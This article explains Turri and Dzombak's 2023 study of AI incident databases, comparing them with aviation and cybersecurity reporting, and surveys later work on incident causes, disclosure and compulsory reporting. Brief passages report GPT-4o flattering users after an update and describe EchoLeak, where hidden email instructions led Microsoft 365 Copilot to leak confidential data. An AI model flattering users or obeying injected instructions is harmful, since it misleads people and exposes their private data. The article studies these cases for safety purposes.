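# Turri and Dzombak's 2023 Study of How AI Incidents Are Documented

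## The AI incident databases and the study that compared them

"Why We Need to Know More: Exploring the State of AI Incident Documentation Practices" is a paper about how people record the harm that AI systems do. Violet Turri and Rachel Dzombak, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in August 2023. They compared the public databases in which volunteers and editors collect cases of AI going wrong with the reporting systems used in aviation and cybersecurity. They found that the AI records held a fair amount of information about where harm occurred but very little about why. The largest of the AI databases has since grown several times over, and in May 2026 Turri made much the same argument at a US government workshop on managing AI incidents.

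### Incidents, reports and taxonomies

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, Sean McGregor, introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) and defined an AI incident as any case where an AI system had caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) now defines an incident more cautiously, as an event in which someone alleges harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system is "implicated".

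The word "alleged" means that editors don't have to settle who is right, and the guide acknowledges that they do not adjudicate every factual claim. "Implicated" means that the system played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as near harm if something outside the system prevented the injury, as when a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked as designed, as when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A hazard that has not yet led to harm or near harm goes into the database as an "issue".

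An incident report is a single document about an incident, most often a news article, and one incident can have many. As of 2021, incident number 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports. McGregor wanted several reports per incident because people often disagree about what happened (in the Boeing case, about how much to blame the technology and how much the humans), and because more text makes an incident easier to find by searching. A lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same event counts as another report, not a new incident. The size of an incident database therefore depends on whether incidents or reports are being counted.

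A taxonomy is the set of fields and categories a database uses to describe each incident. For the AIID, Turri and Dzombak examined a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its fields include the sector where the system was used, the probable level of intent and whether the harm was a near miss. McGregor considered this kind of classification subjective, unlike a report's title or date, and designed the AIID so that outside organisations could each maintain their own taxonomy without having to agree.

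The databases also define "incident" differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists several definitions side by side. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm or an infringement of human rights actually took place, which excludes near misses that the AIID's definition includes. The AIAAIC Repository, a British collection, defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so an event must be public to count.

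### Why people began collecting AI failures

McGregor argues for the AIID by analogy with aviation. Investigators examine aviation accidents and lesser incidents for technical and human factors, and the findings go into a shared database. Fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor credits the record-keeping with part of the decline. AI had no such "collective memory", in McGregor's phrase, so companies kept repeating one another's mistakes.

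McGregor took the 81-fold figure from an aviation blog, and attributes the fall to decades of improvement in safety systems and training. Shared accident records presumably guided some of those improvements, but no one can tell how many from the trend alone.

Some people had already started lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub, but McGregor complained that they were hard to use because someone checking for problems with a particular technology had to page through links. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", as McGregor recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Its entries came to be called "incidents" because the other terms considered did not fit. "Accidents" and "failures" left out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy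 AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share their incidents widely, including through central databases. A footnote added that the report did not mean to suggest a database would be enough to get incidents dealt with. The AIID opened to the public that November, and its first taxonomy was announced the following July.

McGregor had different uses in mind from those Turri and Dzombak would later ask for. In his examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children would come across incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and write requirements accordingly. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation would search for "translate" and find the user whose "good morning" was translated as "attack them", which led to an arrest. McGregor said the database was there to answer the question "what can go wrong when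 someone deploys this system". Both incidents show the reader what can go wrong, but learning why the translation failed would take a different sort of record.

### The three databases, then and now

In *Why We Need to Know More*, a poster that preceded the paper, Turri and Dzombak (2022) counted three public databases of AI incidents: the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and "Where in the World is AI?". Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) interviewed people from each database for *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, which gives the fullest account of who ran them.

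The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, funded the AIID until 2021. The grant-funded Responsible AI Collaborative took over in 2022. Anyone can submit a link to a published document, anonymously if they like, and editors review it before adding it to the database.

Charlie Pownall started the AIAAIC Repository in June 2019 and manages it from the UK with private funding. It is a Google spreadsheet with a website as its front end. Contributors must give an email address, and Pownall, as managing editor, approves each entry at the end of a six-step process. The repository accepts only cases that trusted mainstream media have covered.

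"Where in the World is AI?" was a world map of both helpful and harmful AI systems from the non-profit AI Global. Contributors needed a Google account, and staff checked by hand that each case came from a credible source, such as a well-known publication.

| Database | 2022, Turri and Dzombak | November 2023, Rodrigues and colleagues | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | more than 1,000 reports | 2,872 reports, on 583 incidents and 215 issues | 6,173 reports (May 2026) |
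| AIAAIC Repository | over 850 examples | almost 1,200 entries | almost 1,200 entries (November 2023) |
| Where in the World is AI? | more than 400 examples | offline | offline |

The rows count different things. The AIID figures are counts of documents. The AIAAIC's entries include AI systems, datasets and public concerns as well as incidents. AI Global's map included 97 helpful cases when Rodrigues and colleagues looked at it in February 2022.

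Some of the poster's numbers also look unreliable. Its figure of "more than 1,000" reports for the AIID is the one McGregor had already given in 2021, so it was probably far too low by late 2022. Turri and Dzombak say over 600 people had submitted to the AIID, yet two years later the database's own team, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), thanked 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports. Anonymous submissions may explain part of the gap, or Turri and Dzombak may have counted something else, such as the people who wrote the articles. There was also a fourth collection, J. Patrick Hall's AI Incident Tracker, a GitHub list of links covering 251 incidents, although Hall appears to have stopped adding to it in June 2021. None of this affects the poster's argument, which is about the databases' fields rather than their size.

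The AIID has added incidents faster since the study. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. By late October the home page of the AI Incident Database had reached incident 1783, another 165 in under three months. The true total is probably somewhat lower than the highest identification number, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers. AI Global's map had gone offline by November 2023, when Rodrigues and colleagues counted almost 1,200 entries in the AIAAIC Repository. The OECD runs a newer kind of collection, a monitor that uses software to group news articles into events. It is much larger than the others, and in November 2026 it listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards.

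### The older systems they used for comparison

Turri and Dzombak measured the AI databases against four established systems, three from aviation and one from computer security.

- The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), run by the US Federal Aviation Administration, brings together 11 safety databases and lets a user query several at once.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes its accident and incident data. Investigators examine every case, and users can filter by such things as weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, or search the full written account.
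- The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, takes confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others in aviation. It has collected more than a million.
- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known security flaws, 141,076 of them when McGregor wrote about it. Each flaw has a number of its own, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way and others can build on the list, for instance by scoring how severe each flaw is.

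Turri and Dzombak's choice of standard was fair, since McGregor had named aviation's accident database and CVE as the two models for the AIID, the largest of the AI databases. McGregor had also noted that the analogy with aviation is imperfect because aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI systems are used in settings as different as hospitals and cars. The designers of an AI incident record therefore can't know in advance which details will matter.

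### The study and its method

Turri and Dzombak first presented the work as a poster in 2022 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. The full paper followed in August 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society (pages 576 to 583 of the proceedings). On 14 May 2026, Turri restated the argument in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. McGregor also spoke there that day. NIST plans to use the workshop's results in future guidelines on AI incidents.

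Turri and Dzombak compared the databases' fields more than the incidents recorded in them. They listed the fields of the three AI databases in a table, with one column per database, and grouped them by the kind of information they hold: date, place, sector, responsible parties, the AI system and its data, the harm and its causes, and any response. A blank cell means that the database has no field for that kind of information. Turri and Dzombak then looked at what the four older systems do differently and based their proposals on those differences.

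Such a comparison shows what is absent better than it shows what the databases contain in practice. Anyone with the same forms can check whether a field is missing, and its absence affects every record in the database, however careful the editors are. But the AIID stores the full text of its reports, so the cause of a failure might appear in a news story even if no field records it. A field can also exist without providing much information. CSET's taxonomy has a field for whether harm occurred or was narrowly missed, but the AIID's page for that taxonomy lists 44 incidents as "unclear/unknown", compared with 41 with harm and 15 near misses.

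The comparison cannot show whether fuller records would prevent accidents. That would require following developers who had better records to see whether their systems did less harm, and a rate of harm needs a denominator, such as passenger miles in aviation. McGregor's 2026 slides give the example of autonomous cars, which are becoming safer per mile while more of them take to the road, so the number of incidents could rise even as the technology improves. For a chatbot or a hiring tool, it is hard to say what unit would serve the same purpose as miles. A similar doubt applies to *model cards*, short documents in which a developer describes a model's intended use and known limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes designing such documentation to reliably reduce risk, and not only add transparency, as an unsolved problem.

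Turri and Dzombak assumed that practitioners who understand past failures build better systems, but they doubted that the existing databases provide that understanding. They wrote on the poster that AI incidents keep happening and the causes remain elusive, and asked, "how are we learning from documented incidents?" To answer this, they considered which fields a taxonomy should have, who gets to write the reports, and how records of AI systems made before anything goes wrong could help.

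## What an incident record contains and why causes are missing

Turri and Dzombak's main evidence is the table of fields on their 2022 poster. In the summary below, semicolons separate one database's fields from another's.

| Kind of information | Fields | Databases with a field |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | incident number; AIAAIC ID number | 2 of 3 |
| Description of incident | full and short description; description; title | 3 of 3 |
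| Date | start and end dates; year; year | 3 of 3 |
| Location | location; country; city, state, country and coordinates | 3 of 3 |
| Sector | sector, critical infrastructure affected, public-sector use; sector; domain | 3 of 3 |
| Responsible parties | developer, named entities, party responsible for the system; operator | 2 of 3 |
| AI system | functions, techniques, type of user, level of autonomy and others; purpose | 2 of 3 |
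| The system's data | description of data inputs | 1 of 3 |
| Cause of harm | probable level of intent, type of harm, near miss, basis of any uneven distribution of harm | 1 of 3 |
| Description of harm | lives lost, financial cost, overall severity; general issues, transparency issues | 2 of 3 |
| Impact, legal implications and response (three rows on the poster) | laws covering the incident; "is_good" | two fields in nine cells |

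Turri and Dzombak concluded that the databases focus on an incident's sector and location and fail to capture the causes of harm, its impacts or the response.

In the row on causes, only the AIID has any fields, and of its four, only the level of intent has much to do with why an incident happened. The type of harm, whether the incident was a near miss, and whether the harm fell unevenly on different groups all describe the outcome. A developer could read all four completed fields and still not know what went wrong inside the system.

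The finding about impacts is weaker, because it depends on how Turri and Dzombak categorized the fields. They put lives lost, financial cost and severity under the description of harm, but these could reasonably count as impacts. They may also have missed a field. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor of the AIID, describes the CSET taxonomy as including a few broad causative factors, such as "robustness failure". The poster lists no such factors, perhaps because CSET revised its taxonomy around that time, though labels that broad wouldn't tell a developer what to fix anyway.

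According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classify each incident independently, and their work then undergoes peer review and random quality checks. This process makes the entries more reliable, but it can't add facts that journalists never found out. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites Turri and Dzombak among several critics who say that media reports contain too little information for developers to avoid repeating a mistake.

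### Observable characteristics and underlying causes

Turri and Dzombak explain the gap using two terms from biology. An organism's genotype is its genes, and its phenotype is its visible traits. Erik Hollnagel had already applied the idea to human error. The phenotype of an error is its visible form, such as skipping a step in a procedure, and the genotype is its cause, such as a lapse of memory or a confusing instruction. For an AI incident, the phenotypical categories include date, place, sector and harm, while the genotypical categories are the factors that produced the incident.

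Incidents that look alike can have different causes. In the AIID's incident 434, cars piled up in a tunnel after a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly. In incident 145, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Records listing only the manufacturer, sector and type of system would be much the same for both, although an engineer would probably look for the fault in different places.

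Turri and Dzombak criticise taxonomies for relying too heavily on observable characteristics, but their remedy is to record more of them. They argue that a few coarse categories make different failures look the same, and that many finer ones would let an analyst find incidents that share a telling detail and ask what produced it. They model this on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

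The Aviation Safety Reporting System's *Database Fields*, the form on which analysts code each report, runs to 15 pages. Most of it covers observable facts, such as the phase of flight, the altitude, the weather, whether it was dusk or dark, how many hours the pilot had flown in the last 90 days, who or what noticed the problem, and what the crew did about it. Later fields are closer to causes. Analysts can tick fatigue, distraction, time pressure or workload, and they record who was involved in any communication breakdown, such as the flight crew and air traffic control. On the last page, they mark all the contributing factors from a list of 16 that includes company policy, manuals and staffing, and then choose one primary problem, for which "Ambiguous" is an option.

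An analyst can therefore pull out, for example, every report of a plane straying onto a runway at night after a misunderstanding with the tower, and see whether the same chart or procedure keeps appearing. William Reynard, who directed the ASRS in the 1990s, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many reports that had seemed trivial on their own later helped identify "an underlying factor of real importance", and that the staff stopped trying to define a trivial report.

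The ASRS depends on its sources and analysts as well as its form. The people who report to it were present at the incident, and by Reynard's count more than 70% of their reports contained admitted human errors. Its analysts specialize in air traffic control or flying and can phone the people who reported for more detail. An editor at an AI incident database usually works from a news story by someone who wasn't there, so a 15-page form for AI incidents would mostly be left blank unless the sources changed too.

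Turri and Dzombak suggest recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data, and perhaps its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A user may see some of the inputs and outputs, but usually only the developer can see the training data and weights, so these are hardly observable in the way the weather is to a pilot.

### A mistranslation as an example

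The observable details of Incident 72 in the AIID are easy to fill in from news reports. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over an Arabic post that said "good morning", which Facebook's software had translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The sector is social media, the harm is a wrongful arrest, and the company responsible is known.

The news reports also had some technical background. Facebook had announced in August that it was moving to neural machine translation, and Arabic is hard to translate automatically because it has so many dialects. Pittaras and McGregor used this incident to demonstrate their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which tries to get from such scraps to a technical cause. The annotator works in steps:

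1. Record the system's goal, here translation, which is usually clear from the reports.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal. The database had one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and another in which a Chinese app produced a racial slur.
3. Use those incidents, the reports and expert knowledge to work out how the system was probably built. In this case the labels were "neural network" and "distributional learning", which means learning what words mean from the company they keep.
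4. Repeat the search with the methods added, and choose likely causes of failure. They arrived at "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

This is a sensible guess, and a developer of translation software could use it. But the same causes would fit many translation errors. To learn why this phrase was mistranslated, an investigator would want to know which version of the model produced it, how much text in the man's dialect was in the training data, and whether the older software had translated the phrase correctly. None of that was in the news reports. Annotators who rely on earlier labels may also repeat earlier mistakes.

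### Changes over time

The question about the older software relates to another claim in their study, that AI incident records need longer and more detailed timelines than those in aviation or cybersecurity. An AI system can change whenever its developer modifies the data or retrains the model, so Turri and Dzombak want databases to log such changes. In her 2026 slides, Turri adds that things can also go wrong during the response to an incident, and notes that aviation reports cover the whole flight from loading to disembarkation.

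In two incidents from 2025, the date of a change was the useful clue to the cause. On 25 April, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began flattering its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this case to show how hard causes can be to find. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it thought that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Two of the three databases on the poster recorded only the year of an incident, which is too coarse to show whether it came before or after an update.

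Some incidents don't have clear dates. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Kevin Paeth and four colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. No one knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended because children were taken into foster care. Over such a long period, a system may go through several versions, and each may fail for different reasons. A timeline would help, but only if whoever ran the system had recorded the changes.

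### Flaws shared by many products

Turri and Dzombak also claimed that AI failures "tend to be context- and system-specific". In the older fields, they said, problems typically come from a faulty, often physical, component that many systems share. If they are right, an AI incident record would need a lot of detail about the incident's setting, and a lesson from one incident might not carry over to another.

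The contrast was overstated even for the older fields. CVE lists software flaws, and Reynard's figure for human error suggests that the ASRS was not mainly about faulty parts either. But Turri and Dzombak had qualified the claim with "to date", and they wrote in 2022, before so many companies had built products on the same few general-purpose models.

Their own institute now describes the problem differently. In July 2026 a group that included advisers from the Software Engineering Institute released FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws in AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University warned in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a flaw in one model "could be quietly replicated across dozens of products and services". Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one system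 will often succeed on another, so a researcher may need to warn a dozen organisations. A FLARE-AI user fills in one form, which has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and chooses who receives it. At its launch the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and no one has yet shown that it gets flaws fixed faster.

This is much closer to the case of the faulty aircraft part than the poster allowed. An AI record therefore has to identify the shared component, which many forms do badly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through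 a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left further details to an open text box.

Context still matters, as Turri maintained in 2026 when she described AI behaviour as tightly bound to deployment context, data and model components. Two products may share a weakness that does harm in only one of them, because only that one can read a user's email. The 2022 claim is still a good reason to record the setting in detail, but it is no longer accurate as a general description of how AI fails.

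### How much anyone can know about causes

The AIID's editors agree that causes matter, but Pittaras and McGregor designed their taxonomy to allow for the fact that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. An annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than usual, attaches the passage that supports it, and explains the choice in a comment. Anyone who later learns more can upgrade or correct the label.

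In the first trial, annotators with doctoral-level training labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 49% of the labels "known" and the rest "potential". The "known" share was probably lower for causes, because Pittaras and McGregor say the goals are nearly always known. An incident had on average 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for causes, so if every goal was "known", fewer than two in five of the method and cause labels were.

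By 2024, the taxonomy covered 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database. It includes only technical causes, so it explains little when a system works as designed and someone uses it to make a deepfake. The causes it lists are also fairly general. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the AIID attributed to "distributional bias". They point out that with more information, an investigator might find that the developer had given biased instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training, which would be much easier to correct.

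After reviewing the AIID's incidents, Paeth and colleagues went further, arguing that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. The editors lack some facts because the developer hasn't published them. Even the developer can't recover others, because a customer may have modified the system, the logs may not have recorded the relevant information, or someone may have destroyed the logs. The but-for test also depends on what would have happened without the system, which no one can observe. They concluded that a database would still have gaps even if the law made reporting compulsory.

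This is a good reason not to expect complete records, but a weak excuse for the gaps in existing ones. Most of the blanks in Turri and Dzombak's table are for information that is unavailable rather than unattainable, since somebody usually knows when a model was last retrained or what data went into it. Paeth and colleagues don't estimate how much of the missing information is unattainable. They don't think uncertainty is a reason to give up, since people in aviation and cybersecurity work with it too, and they cite Turri and Dzombak in support of more detailed analysis.

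Software can now do some of the labelling. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to sort the whole AIID by type of risk and severity of harm, and had earlier used one to infer candidate causes from incident reports. This saves a lot of time, but the model works from the same news stories as human labellers, so it lacks the same facts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", and cites Turri and Dzombak for the point that collecting incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk.

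### What a record of an AI agent would need

Ezell and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for filling the gap. They deal with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Like accident investigators, they look for a chain of causes. It can include the way the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. To test each possibility, they say, investigators need three kinds of information:

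- **Activity logs** hold everything that went into and came out of each part of the system, including the user's requests, the web pages it read, its written-out reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation** identifies the exact model and version, and includes a log of changes to the training data, the training methods and the surrounding software.
- **Tool information** covers which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, and any errors they returned.

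They found none of these three in the existing databases. Much of the list is a more exact version of what Turri and Dzombak asked for in 2022, and the main addition is the tools. Because logs can contain private data, Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted or harmless parts in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators.

They test the scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. EchoLeak has a CVE number and Microsoft has fixed it, so the record is satisfactory by cybersecurity standards, but the public documents don't show whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. A developer would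 presumably fix those two faults differently, and without the logs no outsider can check whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right one.

Even full logs might not establish an incident's cause, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak, so they could show which records were missing but not how much those records would have explained.

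Companies also have to keep the records until someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or would be worse, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

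## Who reports incidents and who should

In the 2023 paper, Turri and Dzombak wrote that AI incident trackers "rely heavily on news coverage of AI incidents". The trackers depend on journalists because the companies that build and run AI systems rarely have to disclose anything. On the poster, Turri and Dzombak noted that, unlike aviation and cybersecurity databases, AI databases are not run by the federal government or supported by disclosure laws. As remedies, they considered government oversight of a public database and anonymous reporting.

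### From event to database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harmful event must pass before it reaches a database. Its example of an incident unlikely to get through is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language.

1. Someone has to detect the harm. A person who can't get a loan may never learn that applicants from other postcodes do better.
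2. Someone has to recognise it as an AI failure and not, say, put it down to their own finances.
3. Someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
4. The record has to reach someone who will report it. In this case, no claimant can afford to sue and no journalist takes up the story.
5. The database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it isn't in English.
6. The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident, and a pattern of slightly unfair refusals fits less easily than a crash.

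The losses compound, so if each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would reach the database, though nobody knows the real proportions. A shocking answer from an American chatbot gets through much more easily, because the user sees it, knows an AI wrote it and can post it online.

The fifth step depends heavily on a few volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and most contributors sent in articles they happened to read. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one prolific submitter stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing, or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of the attention it received. The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers, but it groups articles within a rolling four-day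 window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later may count as a second incident.

### What companies disclose about their own incidents

The AIID has tried to get information directly from companies. Since 2023, its editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. They found 163 reports tagged as responses, across 48 incidents, but 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Only five were official statements from a developer or deployer, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist tweets within a day of its launch. Even these gave no details of what the company had learned or would change.

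Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID teaches developers little about technical failures, but argue that it still shows how society responds to them. For example, after fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, the reports recorded what the parents, the school, the police and legislators each did. They also argue more broadly that knowing who is responsible doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. The way responses were tagged weakens that comparison. An anonymous maker of deepfakes can't issue an official statement, so those responses came from other people and are evidence of public concern more than of anyone being held to account.

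Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their financial filings are another place to look for incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident. They found specific mentions of four incidents, and three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278 others, the filings had general language about the same kind of technology or harm. Two of the four were at Zillow, which reported a charge of about $304 million for winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors, which reported a $478 million restructuring item after it suspended its Cruise self-driving cars.

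Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found a similar figure in a larger sample. They combined the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and found that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 matched incidents themselves, or 1.7%. Filings had covered the type of risk, if not the incident itself, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, which seldom give any one person grounds to sue.

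Neither study shows that a company broke the law. Securities filings exist to inform investors, and most AI incidents are too small to matter to an Alphabet shareholder. Companies might also have acknowledged incidents in blog posts, which neither team searched. The studies do show that financial disclosure can't replace incident reporting, particularly because it leaves out private companies. OpenAI, which is private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

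### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

News coverage would be less of a problem if it rose and fell with the real number of incidents. Self-driving cars are a rare case where this can be checked, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, compared the state's collision reports with the AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never recorded more than four incidents, and the two series were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123).

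Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". They did this once with the AIID's data and once with California's. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible improvement over chance a pair of ratings achieves:

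kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the AIID's data gave almost no indication of the phase that the crash reports implied.

The result compares phases, not individual incidents, so it doesn't mean that the AIID missed 94% of crashes or got them wrong. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had collisions in every month, so the two could not agree in those months. The AIID series also seems to have included Teslas under human supervision, which California's reports on autonomous testing would leave out. Abraham and colleagues give the period as 85 months, but their dates span 74. Still, anyone who used the AIID to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous would have been misled, and most kinds of AI have no compulsory records to check it against.

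In early 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* cited the post as a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who are on the AIID's side, cite this as a warning about how much authority people give to an informal post.

Compulsory reports have faults too. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that these reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, and that several can describe the same crash. The number of reports also doesn't measure risk. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but the industry's estimate of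 the total miles its cars had driven also roughly doubled between June 2024 and May 2025.

### The case for a compulsory repository

Turri and Dzombak hoped that government oversight of a public database would lead to better coordinated responses, analysis and policy. In 2026 Turri proposed a mandatory, federally overseen repository. She emphasised the quality of the evidence it would collect, because people with first-hand knowledge would file the reports and someone could investigate them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the nonprofit Future Society has also called for a national database, and the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI are among those that have backed one.

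Turri and Dzombak concede that the current voluntary system encourages many parties with different perspectives to help curate the databases. Losing those perspectives would be a real loss if a government repository replaced the databases. A lender that doesn't think its model treats some postcodes unfairly is unlikely to report the problem, and an outside group might be the only one to raise it. But a government wouldn't have to close the public databases, so the two could coexist.

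Evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of reporting in nine US industries, cite a study of state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Under these laws, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

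The usual model for investigations is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no power to regulate or punish anyone and lets outside experts and companies take part. Wei and Heim say that this independence makes the process more collaborative, and that companies join partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. An official investigation can uncover much more than the press can. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, published investigation reports helped one researcher identify 24 sources of risk. But an agency this thorough could investigate only a small share of AI incidents, because the AIID alone adds dozens every month. It would need a rule for choosing among them, which Turri and Dzombak don't discuss.

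### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people

Compulsory reporting mostly captures serious harm that a company already knows about. For the rest, Turri and Dzombak looked to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which depends on people volunteering accounts of their own mistakes. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude, but nothing happens:

1. The pilot sends a report to NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, and not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does.
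2. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions while they still have a name and number.
3. NASA removes the details that could identify the pilot before it shares the report.
4. The FAA can't use the report to take action against the pilot, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it will generally waive the penalty, provided that the pilot broke the rule inadvertently and reported to NASA within ten days.

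Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the design. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, some with information not available from any other source.

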